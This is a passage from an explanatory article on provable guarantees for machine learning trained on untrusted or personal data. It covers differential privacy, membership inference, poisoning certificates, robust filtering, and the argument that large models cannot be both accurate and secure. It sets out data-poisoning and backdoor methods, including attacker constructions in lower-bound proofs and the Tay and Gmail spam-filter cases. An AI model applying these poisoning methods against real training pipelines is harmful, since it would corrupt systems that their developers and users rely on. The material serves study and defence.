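# Security guarantees achievable for machine learning trained on untrusted or sensitive data

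## What a guarantee means when the training data cannot be trusted

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which can be millions or billions of numbers, until the model reproduces the patterns in a set of examples. For the largest models, those examples come from web pages, social media, messages typed on phones, and records about patients or customers. Nobody vets most of this material, so a stranger can add false examples. Much of it is also personal, and a trained model can reveal some of it. Researchers in secure training study what limits they can prove on how much such a model reveals about each person whose data went into it, and on how far false data can change its behaviour.

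Few protections for machine learning have security proofs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that widely used algorithms lack information-theoretic security proofs like those in cryptography, and that engineers adopt most protections because they appear to work. The few real guarantees all have conditions, and understanding a guarantee mostly means understanding which attackers and changes to the data it covers and how much the protection reduces accuracy.

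### How examples become a model

Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example; a language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The algorithm moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

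El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, write the gradient in a way that makes the security problem visible. If N users supply data, and user n's data yields the vector gₙ, then each step uses the average of those vectors:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N, followed by θ ← θ − γg

where γ is the step size. (In practice each step usually averages over a random batch of the data.) An ordinary average puts no limit on what one member can do to it. If 999 contributors send the number 0 and one sends 1,000,000, the average is 1,000. Someone who supplies only text cannot send an arbitrary vector, so this is a worst case, but the pull is real. It also leaves a trace: whatever a person's data did to the average is now somewhere in the parameters, where an observer may be able to find it. Limiting the pull of each contribution therefore helps against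 tampering and leakage alike, and it costs accuracy whenever the contribution was honest and informative.

### The observer and the poisoner

An observer wants to learn about somebody's data and may need only to query the finished model. The basic attack is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given example was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, point to genomic datasets of people who share a diagnosis, where knowing that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis. In an extraction attack, the observer gets the model to output training examples, which works because models memorise particular examples, sometimes word for word. Extraction attacks often use membership inference as a component,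 so blocking membership inference often blocks extraction too.

Data poisoning means adding, removing or changing training examples in order to change the model. What an attacker can do depends on their access to the data. Anyone with a website can insert examples, someone who labels data can relabel them, and someone with access to the stored dataset can delete or replace them. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a scanning service but antivirus software assigns the labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes bounded attackers, who can alter each example only slightly, from unbounded ones, who can inject any data. In both cases, it assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its starting parameters and the rest of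 the training data. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a guarantee that relies on the attacker not knowing these things fails once the attacker learns them.

The contamination rate, η, is the fraction of the training data, or of the contributors, that the attacker controls. Some guarantees assume a fixed η and others a fixed number of bad examples, and the difference between these assumptions grows with the dataset. To control one per cent of the data, an attacker would need 10,000 examples in a dataset of a million and ten million in a dataset of a billion. A hundred bad examples would be a tiny fraction of either. If η is measured over contributors, a single operator with a thousand fake accounts counts as a thousand contributors.

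Poisoners also differ in their goals. Attempts to ruin overall accuracy are usually caught by ordinary performance monitoring. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on a single test input barely changes the average, and NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attacker needs some control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training data. NIST considers poisoning hard to mount outside the laboratory, but it lists real cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and mass emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what users sent them.

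### Differential privacy

The main guarantee against the observer is differential privacy, a condition on the training algorithm that dates from 2006. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit of data. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

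The outcome can be a single prediction or the complete list of parameters. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the inequality holds in both directions. With δ = 0 (pure differential privacy), adding or removing one unit changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε.

*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) uses a survey method from 1965 as its first example of differential privacy. A respondent who is asked an embarrassing question flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A person with the embarrassing property says yes 75% of the time and a person without it 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single yes is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but an analyst who knows the coin probabilities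 can still estimate the overall rate. In training, the randomness usually comes from noise that the algorithm adds to gradients after clipping them to a maximum length.

The value of δ matters because an algorithm that publishes each record outright with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ of one in a million, it exposes one person on average, so δ should be far below one over the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of failure catastrophic and distinguishes it from the graceful failure of the usual noise-adding methods, in which a somewhat larger ε still holds.

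Differential privacy concerns the effect of taking part. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker who joins an early study of smoking and cancer. The study finds the link, and his insurer raises his premium. This would have happened even if he had not joined, so it is not a breach under differential privacy. The protection against the effects of taking part holds whatever computing power an observer has, and even if the observer knows every record except one. Later processing of the model cannot weaken it unless someone goes back to the original data. Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019), in *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, object that assuming an observer who knows all but one record often vastly overestimates what real attackers know, and so reduces accuracy more than necessary.

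Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data, and then sees the model. For a given ε, with δ near 0, Bayes' rule implies that the odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so the observer's probability can rise to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the version for any starting belief. The table shows the highest probability of membership that the observer can justifiably reach.

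| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1.65 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 2 | ×7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 8 | ×2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

An observer learns little at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 8 a wild guess can turn into near certainty. The meaning of any such figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) recommends judging a release by the change in belief. Someone who goes from 95% to 96% sure has not learned much from the model.

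These are upper limits, and actual attacks tend to fall well short of them. Lowy and colleagues call the theoretical guarantee at ε of 7 or more "essentially vacuous", but argue that models with such values resist the best known membership attacks because a realistic observer does not know all the other records. If the observer knows only a pool twice the size of the dataset, from which the dataset was randomly drawn, then one standard mechanism with ε = 7.5 can behave, for some pools, as though ε were 0.1. The observer could then guess membership correctly at most 52.5% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on an assumption about what the observer knows, which the definition of differential privacy was meant to avoid.

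Practitioners accept large values of ε because small ones reduce accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues report that ε is typically below 1 for simple statistics, while deep learning practitioners usually allow values up to 10. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The best ordinary models reach about 90% accuracy, while a fully private one with ε = 8 reached 39.2%.

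### One unit, many units, many looks

An ε can be interpreted only if the privacy unit is known. This is the unit of data that the guarantee protects, such as a text sequence, a document, or all of one user's data. A training run with a respectable guarantee per sequence can still have a worthless one per person.

Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that differential privacy gives to several units of data together. Under pure differential privacy, a group of k units has a guarantee of kε. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this to criticize language models whose guarantees cover small pieces of text: if a user repeats a secret in five emails and ε is 3 for each piece, the secret can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^15, more than three million. δ also grows, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) according to *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive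 Features* (2024). At ε = 2 and ten units, a δ of one in ten billion becomes about 0.8%. The same paper describes the standard fix, which is to keep at most k examples from each user, so that group privacy gives a guarantee for the user as a whole. This guarantee weakens as ε or k increases.

Composition deals with repeated use of the same data. If one private computation has ε₁ and δ₁, and a second one, which may depend on the first result, has ε₂ and δ₂, then the pair has ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂; *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) lists this among its basic tools. For training it would be ruinous, because every gradient step is another look at the data. Ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 would add up to 100. The advanced composition theorem, as stated in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), gives a much better total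 for t steps in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′:

ε_total = ε·√(2t·ln(1/δ′)) + tε(e^ε − 1)

With δ′ at one in a million, the same ten thousand steps give a total ε of about 6.3. The main term grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Without this slower growth, private training of large models would be impractical.

Group privacy also limits data poisoning. If an attacker changes k units of the training data, no outcome can become more than e^(kε) times as likely, including the outcome that the model gets a particular input wrong. Suppose that error has a 1% chance after training on clean data. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who adds ten examples can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 2, the factor is e^20, about 485 million, so the bound rules nothing out. Differentially private models therefore have some provable resistance to poisoning, but at the values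 of ε common in deep learning, the proof covers a handful of examples at best.

### Certificates, and defences nobody has broken yet

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change to the training data up to a stated size. For example, it might show that a classifier will label a particular photograph a stop sign no matter which twenty examples an attacker inserts. Researchers also certify weaker properties; *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes the general aim as proving a bound on the worst-case impact of any poisoning strategy.

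Sosnin and colleagues obtain their guarantee by following the whole training run. At each step they compute a region of parameter values that contains every result the permitted changes could produce, and at the end they check whether the prediction is the same throughout the region. Other methods train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. In both cases the certificate is sound, meaning that the permitted changes cannot alter a certified prediction. It is also incomplete, because the computed region is larger than necessary, so some predictions that no attacker could change are not certified. The certificate covers only stability, so a wrong prediction can also be certified.

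Most defences against poisoning have no such proof. The evidence for them is that they stopped the attacks their designers tried, so its strength depends on how thorough those tests were. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images, and only about a fifth on ImageNet. The reviewers also ran a selection of the defences, completing roughly 2,800 experiments, and found that results on small images did not carry over. On ImageNet, only one defence both kept the model accurate and stopped the backdoors. Against one of the others, BadNets, the oldest attack tested, still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

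An empirical defence may hold up for years, even against attacks it was never tested on, but the evidence for it comes only from attacks that somebody has thought of. A certificate also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within its stated size limit, which is often small.

### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound is a theorem that no method of a given kind can have an error below a certain level. For example, suppose n people each hold a number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm must estimate their average with ε = δ = 0. Changing one person's number then doesn't change the probability of any output, so neither does changing everyone's numbers one at a time. The algorithm therefore has the same output distribution whether all the numbers are 0 or all are 1. For any answer, the errors in these two cases add up to at least 1, so the expected error is at least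 1/2 in at least one of them.

With a positive ε, the argument weakens measurably. Here ε applies to replacing one person's number. By group privacy, the probability of any outcome differs by a factor of at most e^(nε) between the all-0 and all-1 datasets, so on at least one of them the algorithm lands on the wrong side of 1/2 with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(nε)). With ε = 0.5, that bound is 27% for two people but about one in 22,000 for twenty, which is too small to be much of an obstacle. Quite a few impossibility results in this field similarly matter when data are scarce relative to what one wants to learn, so it is useful to work out how scarce the data must be for a given result to apply.

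The toy theorem also leaves many cases open. It concerns the worst case, so if the numbers always lie near 0.3, an algorithm that ignores the data and answers 0.3 is perfectly private and nearly right. It concerns a stated accuracy, so it does not constrain someone who can accept an error of 1/2. It applies only to methods that satisfy this definition with this unit, so it does not cover weaker guarantees, such as one that protects a single document rather than a whole person.

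Disputes about these guarantees usually concern the worst case. The bounds that El-Mhamdi and colleagues collect for private averaging have the form "for any private method there exists an input with a large error", so the error could still be small on every dataset that occurs in practice. They also cite a favourable case, in which learning can withstand poisoning because most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data from one common distribution. The obstacle is heterogeneity, the degree to which honest contributors' data differ from one another, because false data are easy to hide among honest data that already vary. They think the favourable case is unrealistic for large models, whose contributors write differently and would continue the same sentence in different ways.

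## The 2022 argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

In a 2022 paper, revised in 2023, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue from the differences between honest contributors that nobody can train a large model that is both highly accurate and secure, and that better engineering won't change this. They call for a moratorium on deploying such models at scale. The mathematical core of their argument is a pair of lower bounds on the error in estimating an average. Both bounds are correct, but one can dispute whether training a language model is like estimating an average, and how bad the errors implied by the bounds would be.

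### From users' writing to an average of vectors

The argument starts with the supply of text. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce a hundred times as much text as all those books. Developers who want more data therefore end up using text written by strangers. Social media conversations made up half of the training text for PaLM, a Google language model, while Wikipedia made up 4%. Some online accounts are also fake, and Facebook removed about 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.

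Large models also fit their training data very closely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the best accuracy comes from models with enough parameters to memorise the data, and some theorems suggest that accuracy requires this. The number of parameters, d, is the dimension of the space in which training takes place, and the researchers expect d to keep growing.

Heterogeneity has two sources. The first is that each person supplies only a small sample of what they might have written. The gradient computed from a person's m examples typically differs from that person's long-run average by about σ√(d/m), where σ is the spread of a single example in one coordinate. This error would shrink if everybody wrote more. The second source is that people disagree, so no single set of parameters suits them all, however much they write.

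El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that securing the training of a large model is unlikely to be easier than securing an average, because each training step uses the average of the users' gradients. In their clearest example, a toy problem, user n's loss is ‖θ − xₙ‖², the squared distance between the parameters θ and some vector xₙ. The θ with the smallest total loss is the average of the xₙ. A method that could solve every learning problem securely could therefore also average securely, so if secure averaging is impossible, no such method exists.

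The argument assumes an attacker who can choose gradients directly, which a poisoner who submits text can't do. To justify this assumption, the paper cites a theorem from related work on linear and logistic regression, two simple models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. The theorem shows that, when each user gets a personalised model, a malicious user can approximately reproduce with false data any damage they could do with false gradients. The proof relies on the loss being convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which isn't true of neural networks.

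### The two lower bounds

Suppose N users each hold a vector of d numbers, with length at most Δ, and an algorithm has to estimate the average.

The privacy bound covers every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm whose privacy unit is a whole user. For any such algorithm there is some set of vectors on which

expected squared error ≥ C · dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

where C depends on ε and δ and does not fall as privacy gets stricter. Ignoring C and the logarithm, this is dΔ²/N². It is fairly easy to see why the dimension appears. One user can move the average by about Δ/N. To hide whether that user took part, the algorithm has to blur the average by roughly that amount, and it has to do so in all d directions, since it can't know in advance which way the user's vector will point. Independent blurs of size Δ/N in d directions have a total squared length of dΔ²/N².

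The poisoning bound concerns f malicious users among the N. No algorithm can guarantee a squared distance of at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

between its estimate and the average of the honest users. Here the proof takes only a few lines. Pick any direction u, a vector of length 1. Suppose N − f users send the vector −Δu and the other f send +Δu. There are two stories that fit:

- The f users at +Δu are the attackers. The honest average is then −Δu.
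- The f users at +Δu are an honest minority, and the attackers are hiding in the large group. The honest users are then N − 2f people at −Δu and f people at +Δu, and their average is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.

The algorithm receives the same vectors either way, so it must give the same answer. But the two honest averages lie 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so the answer is at least fΔ/(N − f) away from one of them. The square of that distance is twice the bound in the theorem.

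More computing power or a better test would not help distinguish the two situations, because they produce identical data. When the minority is honest, the attackers send data that agrees with the majority, and the harm comes from a defence that discards the minority's data.

### How large the errors are

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the poisoning bound with a model of d = 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. If each entry of a vector is around 1 in size, the vector's length is about √d, so Δ² is about 10¹². Multiplying this by the factor f²/(N − f)², which is about 10⁻⁶, gives a lower bound of about 10⁶ on the squared error.

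However, the vectors in this example have squared lengths of up to 10¹². Dividing the squared error by Δ² gives a relative squared error of 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is off by a thousandth of the length of one user's vector, or by about 0.001 in a typical entry of size 1. Relative to Δ, the unavoidable error is f/(N − f), which does not depend on the dimension.

Simply capping every vector at length Δ and taking the ordinary average also comes close to this optimum. Each of the f malicious vectors then lies at most 2Δ from the honest average, so together they shift the result by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the lower bound. If a thousandth of the users are malicious, they can shift the capped average by at most 0.002Δ.

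The privacy bound changes in the same way. With Δ = √d it becomes d²/N², and El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which is out of reach for a trillion parameters. Dividing by Δ² gives d/N², a relative error of √d/N. What accuracy requires is then that N be much larger than √d. For a trillion parameters √d is a million. With a billion users the relative error is about a thousandth, while with a million users the noise is as long as the vectors themselves. (The logarithmic factor weakens the proved bound by a further 640,000 or so at this size. That is probably an artefact of the proof: Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, cite matching upper and lower bounds for private convex training in which the error grows as √d/(εn) for n records.)

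This doesn't prove the optimists right, because an error that is small relative to Δ can still be large relative to the average gradient, whose direction training needs. The average can be far shorter than the individual gradients. If a billion honest gradients point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about Δ/32,000, and an error of Δ/1,000 would be about thirty times as long. Near the end of training, the honest gradients cancel almost completely, so even an attacker who controls a small share of the gradients can keep the model away from its best parameters. The problem could be mild or severe depending on how closely honest gradients agree, which neither theorem covers.

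### From averages back to models

The limits on averaging do not necessarily apply to models. A developer only needs a method that works for text, and no real dataset looks like the worst case for averaging, which consists of two clumps of identical vectors at opposite ends of a line. Later work has tried to narrow this gap in the argument from both sides.

*A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) describes a lower bound in which the unavoidable error grows with heterogeneity, measured as the variance of the honest participants' gradients. The survey also notes that this measure is restrictive and may exclude problems as basic as least-squares regression. Other researchers have since proposed a different measure and proved lower bounds for it too, so the impossibility does not depend on a single definition of heterogeneity.

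The most direct extension comes from one of the original co-authors. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones, protected by either of two standard defences. One is the clipped mean, the capped average from above. The other is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. If

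D ≥ 169 H²/P²

then, with probability at least 1 − 2/D, some set of P poisoned examples makes any model the attacker chooses a stationary point, meaning that training stays there if it ever arrives.

Each gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, whatever its length. In high dimension D, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the pulls of honest examples mostly cancel, and Hoang shows that their average is at most 12/√D. Attackers can coordinate so that their pulls add up instead of canceling. Each poisoned example can therefore contribute about √D times as much to the total pull as an honest one.

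With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But the theorem also requires that the honest inputs be equally likely to point in every direction and that H be at least 6,272·D·ln D, which is about 150 billion honest examples for a model of this size. A variant covers smaller datasets if P is at least 728√(H ln D). With a billion honest examples, that is about 87 million poisoned ones, or 8% of the total. The theorem also doesn't show that training would reach the stationary point.

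The experimental results are more worrying than the constants. Hoang trained a linear regression on 5,000 honest points with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging, and found that two poisoned points did serious damage. On the small images of MNIST and FashionMNIST, the error first fell and then rose as the model grew, even with at most 1% poisoning. In the regression experiments, the best model size shrank as the number of poisoned points increased. The simulated attacker could send gradients directly, which favours the attack. Hoang gives only an informal argument for neural networks and expects their threshold to be higher, but still suggests that models in highly adversarial settings should not grow beyond billions of parameters.

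The geometric median and coordinate-by-coordinate rules have a weakness that statisticians already knew about, and better defences exist.

### How filtering finds a conspiracy

If honest data has a variance of 1 in each of d coordinates, a typical point lies about √d from the mean, which is 100 when d is 10,000. An attacker can replace 1% of the points with points that also lie 100 away, all in the same direction. None is unusually far out, so no check on single points can remove them without also deleting many honest ones. Together they shift the average by 1. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the median of each coordinate and the geometric median don't solve this. In bad cases, both have an error of order η√d, where η is the contamination rate.

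*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gave efficient ways around the problem. The main insight is that an algorithm doesn't need to find every bad point. Bad points scattered in random directions cancel out and do little harm. To move the average, they have to lie in a similar direction, which increases the variance in that direction. If a fraction η of the points shifts the average by s, those points lie on average s/η away in that direction, and they add at least η(s/η)² = s²/η to the variance. In the example above, they add 100, whereas the variance of honest data would be 1.

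Filtering uses this as follows:

1. Compute the average of the points and their covariance matrix, and from the matrix find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would produce, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction, and pick out the fraction η that lies furthest away.
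4. Delete each of these points with a probability proportional to its squared distance, so that the furthest one is certain to go. Return to step 1.

The procedure deletes some honest points too. But most of the excess variance comes from bad points, so each round removes, in expectation, at least as many bad points as honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that with probability at least 2/3, the loss of honest points stays within a small multiple of η throughout. Other versions of the deletion step fail much less often. Every round removes at least one point, so the procedure must end. When it ends, no direction has suspiciously large variance, which is enough to guarantee that the remaining bad points have not moved the average far.

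If the honest data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the final error is at most a constant times σ√η, regardless of the dimension d. The method of Lai and colleagues has an extra factor of √(log d), which is about 5 for a trillion dimensions, whereas √d would be a million.

No method can do better than σ√η in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose a fraction η of people honestly have the value σ/√η and everyone else has the value 0. The variance is then about σ² and the mean is σ√η. If everyone's true value were 0, an attacker could produce the same data by faking that fraction, but the true mean would be 0. Stronger assumptions can reduce the error, which falls to about η√(log(1/η)) for Gaussian data with known variance.

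### Why the positive and negative results do not conflict

In the earlier example of a trillion parameters and one bad user in a thousand, the poisoning bound gives an unavoidable distance of 1,000, while filtering with σ = 1 guarantees a distance of about 0.03, up to a constant. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about honest users.

In the worst case of the poisoning bound, an honest minority differs from everyone else by 2Δ in a single direction. The honest variance in that direction is about 4ηΔ², so σ is about 2Δ√η and the filtering guarantee σ√η is about 2ηΔ, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of 2. When σ = 1, honest people differ just as much in total, but their differences spread evenly over a trillion directions, so a conspiracy stands out.

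The argument therefore depends on whether honest users differ from one another in a few shared directions or in many independent ones. Real users are presumably somewhere in between. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that one can often guess who wrote a message from its style and content, which shows that people differ, but not in how many independent ways. Some groups of users do differ from the rest in a shared direction. If one user in a thousand writes in a language with few speakers, the gradients of those users share a large component, and a filter set to remove a thousandth of the data could remove exactly theirs.

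The opposite and favourable extreme is homogeneous users with plenty of data each. Their vectors nearly coincide, so any honest majority can outvote the attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that learning would intuitively be private too, because removing one of many interchangeable people changes almost nothing. (This is weaker than differential privacy, which has to hold for every dataset, including one with an unusual person in it.) But each user would need a very large amount of data. Someone who types 300 words a day for ten years produces about a million words. If each word is one example and the model has a trillion parameters, the formula σ√(d/m) implies that this person's gradient would still differ from its long-run average by about 1,000σ, so even people with identical habits would look different.

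### How much data filtering needs

Filtering needs about d/η points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about d/η² for the sharper Gaussian guarantee. In training, each point is a whole gradient with d entries. The table compares this requirement with the sizes of three datasets, assuming a contamination rate for each.

| Data | d | η | Points needed (d/η) | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
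| Word vectors from GloVe, an older language tool | 300 | 10% | 3,000 | 100 words |
| Linear classifier on MNIST digits | 7,840 | 1% | 784,000 | 60,000 images |
| Model with a trillion parameters, one gradient per user | 10¹² | 0.1% | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ users |

The shortfall for the trillion-parameter model is a factor of a million. If one instead computed a gradient for every word, the requirement would roughly match everything a billion people type in a decade. Preparing for a higher contamination rate than one expects reduces the requirement but increases the error. The requirement still can't fall much below d, because with fewer points than dimensions, honest data have a large variance in some directions by chance, which makes the test in step 2 uninformative.

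Filtering is practical for small problems. Lai and colleagues ran their related method on 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that the original filtering algorithm would have needed far too many samples, and proves a nearly tight bound on the number required. It also shows that the method works under much weaker assumptions about the honest data. Its experiments used up to hundreds of dimensions.

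The word vectors in the table come from *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), which tested robust estimators on data from language models, image models and word lists when data points are scarce. One estimator that did well on the language-model data did worse on the word vectors, apparently because it depends on the shape of the honest data. A guarantee that holds only up to a constant factor can allow poor results like this. In one experiment with 10% corruption, only two of the estimators clearly beat the plain average, even when points far outnumbered dimensions.

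Filtering is also relevant to Hoang's regression result, which covers only the clipped mean and the geometric median. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the honest labels contain no noise, and the current model differs from the true one by a vector v. The honest gradients then have mean v and a variance of at most 2‖v‖² in any direction, so the filtering error is at most a constant times √η·‖v‖. For small η this error is smaller than ‖v‖, so the filtered gradient should still point roughly towards the true model, in any dimension. The main version of the theorem already assumes more than enough honest data for this. Hoang leaves open whether the attack extends to all robust averaging rules, and in this simple case it appears not to.

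### Privacy when only a few directions matter

The privacy bound has a different weakness. It sums the error over all d coordinates, including those that hardly affect the model's behavior.

Private training adds noise of equal strength in every direction. If the loss changes in only k directions, then only the noise in those k directions does any damage, and √k can replace √d. Li and colleagues make this precise without requiring the other directions to be completely flat. Let G_k be the greatest length a gradient can have after one removes its component in the best k-dimensional subspace. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above 1/2, then for convex losses the excess training loss is at most of order

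G₀R · (√(ln(1/δ)) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

where R is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones and n is the number of records. The formula does not contain d. With c = 1, a million records, ε = 1 and δ of one in ten million, the second factor is about 0.00025, for a thousand parameters or a trillion.

To see whether real models meet such a condition, Li and colleagues examined the gradients of language models during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A few directions accounted for most of each gradient. This may explain why earlier researchers could fine-tune large models with ε between 2 and 6 with only a moderate loss of accuracy, although the theory of the time predicted that large models would do badly. The explanation hasn't been proven for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object to how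 people describe such results, because private fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but not the people whose text was used to train the original model.

A developer could also try to find the important directions first and add noise only there. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) gives differentially private algorithms for finding the subspace of these directions when the data lie in or very near it. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) shows where this stops working. The data come from a Gaussian distribution that varies only within a random k-dimensional subspace. If the algorithm is given the subspace, its error is about √(k/n) + k/n, which doesn't depend on d. If it isn't, and n log n is at most k, every private algorithm has an error of at least √(dk)/n with probability at least 1/4.

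The proof uses the fact that n samples reveal at most n of the k important directions, and the rest could lie anywhere in the full d-dimensional space. An algorithm that must hide each sample therefore has to add noise in every direction. With d = 10¹², k = 10⁶ and n = 10⁴, the error is about 110 if the subspace is known and at least 100,000 if it is unknown. Once n exceeds k by about 1/ε, the algorithm can learn the subspace exactly and the extra error disappears. Low dimension therefore helps when there are more samples than important directions, which seems plausible for fine-tuning if those directions are few.

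The 2026 theorem is compatible with the result of Li and colleagues, whose method never needs to find the subspace, because the two results use different measures of error. Gaucher and colleagues measure the distance to the true mean, so noise in an irrelevant direction counts in full, whereas such noise barely affects the loss, which Li and colleagues measure. People usually care about the loss of a trained model, and by that measure the privacy half of the 2022 argument is considerably weaker than its formula suggests.

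Poisoning doesn't get weaker in this way, because an attacker can aim at a direction that matters. A low dimension helps against poisoning only if the developer restricts training to directions chosen in advance. Hoang recommends this kind of dimension reduction, but in the experiments a model that is too small is inaccurate even when nobody attacks it.

### Secrets in other people's data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues have another objection to differential privacy, which would apply even if strong guarantees did not reduce accuracy. The definition covers only the data a person contributes, but much of the sensitive information about a person is in data that others contribute. Parents write to each other about a child's illness, an employee pastes an industrial secret into an email, and rumours about a celebrity spread through thousands of accounts. One person's medical data can reveal the conditions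 of relatives. Police in California identified the Golden State Killer from DNA evidence although no database contained his own DNA.

Removing the child's data from the training set would do nothing, because the child never contributed any. If ten relatives and teachers mention the illness and ε is 1 per user, group privacy under pure differential privacy allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. This is harder to excuse than the smoker's higher premium, which followed from a general fact, because the leak reveals a particular fact about one identifiable child. The guarantee of differential privacy still holds here, but it isn't what most people mean by privacy.

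El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose correlated differential privacy as a remedy. This is a family of stricter definitions that account for links between people's data. Meeting such a definition would require more noise, which would worsen the conflict with accuracy. They also suggest teaching an algorithm which messages violate somebody's privacy and letting it clean the training data, but they concede that no reliable way of doing this exists yet.

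They also consider their own model of poisoning too optimistic. It assumes that honest users supply material worth learning from, but many real people write abuse and repeat propaganda. It also assumes that malicious users are a minority, but text generators make fake accounts easy to create. To counter fake accounts, they propose certifying who supplies data, ideally with a proof of personhood, a digital identifier that each person can hold only once. They also want large, secure public collections of human judgments about how influential algorithms should behave, and they want regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law until its developer shows otherwise.

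Of these proposals, certification would most directly reduce the unavoidable poisoning error, which is f/(N − f) relative to Δ. If identity checks cut malicious accounts from one in a thousand to one in a million, that error would fall by a factor of about a thousand, with no change to the model or the training algorithm.

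## Classification when the attacker aims at one test case

Even with identity checks, attackers will control some share of the data. For binary classification, theorists know fairly precisely how much error a given share makes unavoidable for any learning algorithm. That error depends heavily on whether the attacker knows which test case the model will classify.

### Attackers without a target

In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the attacker chooses it freely. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under this model.

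Two classifiers, A and B, that disagree about a single email are enough for the argument. Suppose this email makes up a fraction η/(1 − η) of honest data. If A is right, honest copies with A's label make up (1 − η) · η/(1 − η) = η of the training data, and the attacker uses their whole share, also η, for copies with B's label. If B is right, the attacker adds copies with A's label instead. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of η/(1 − η).

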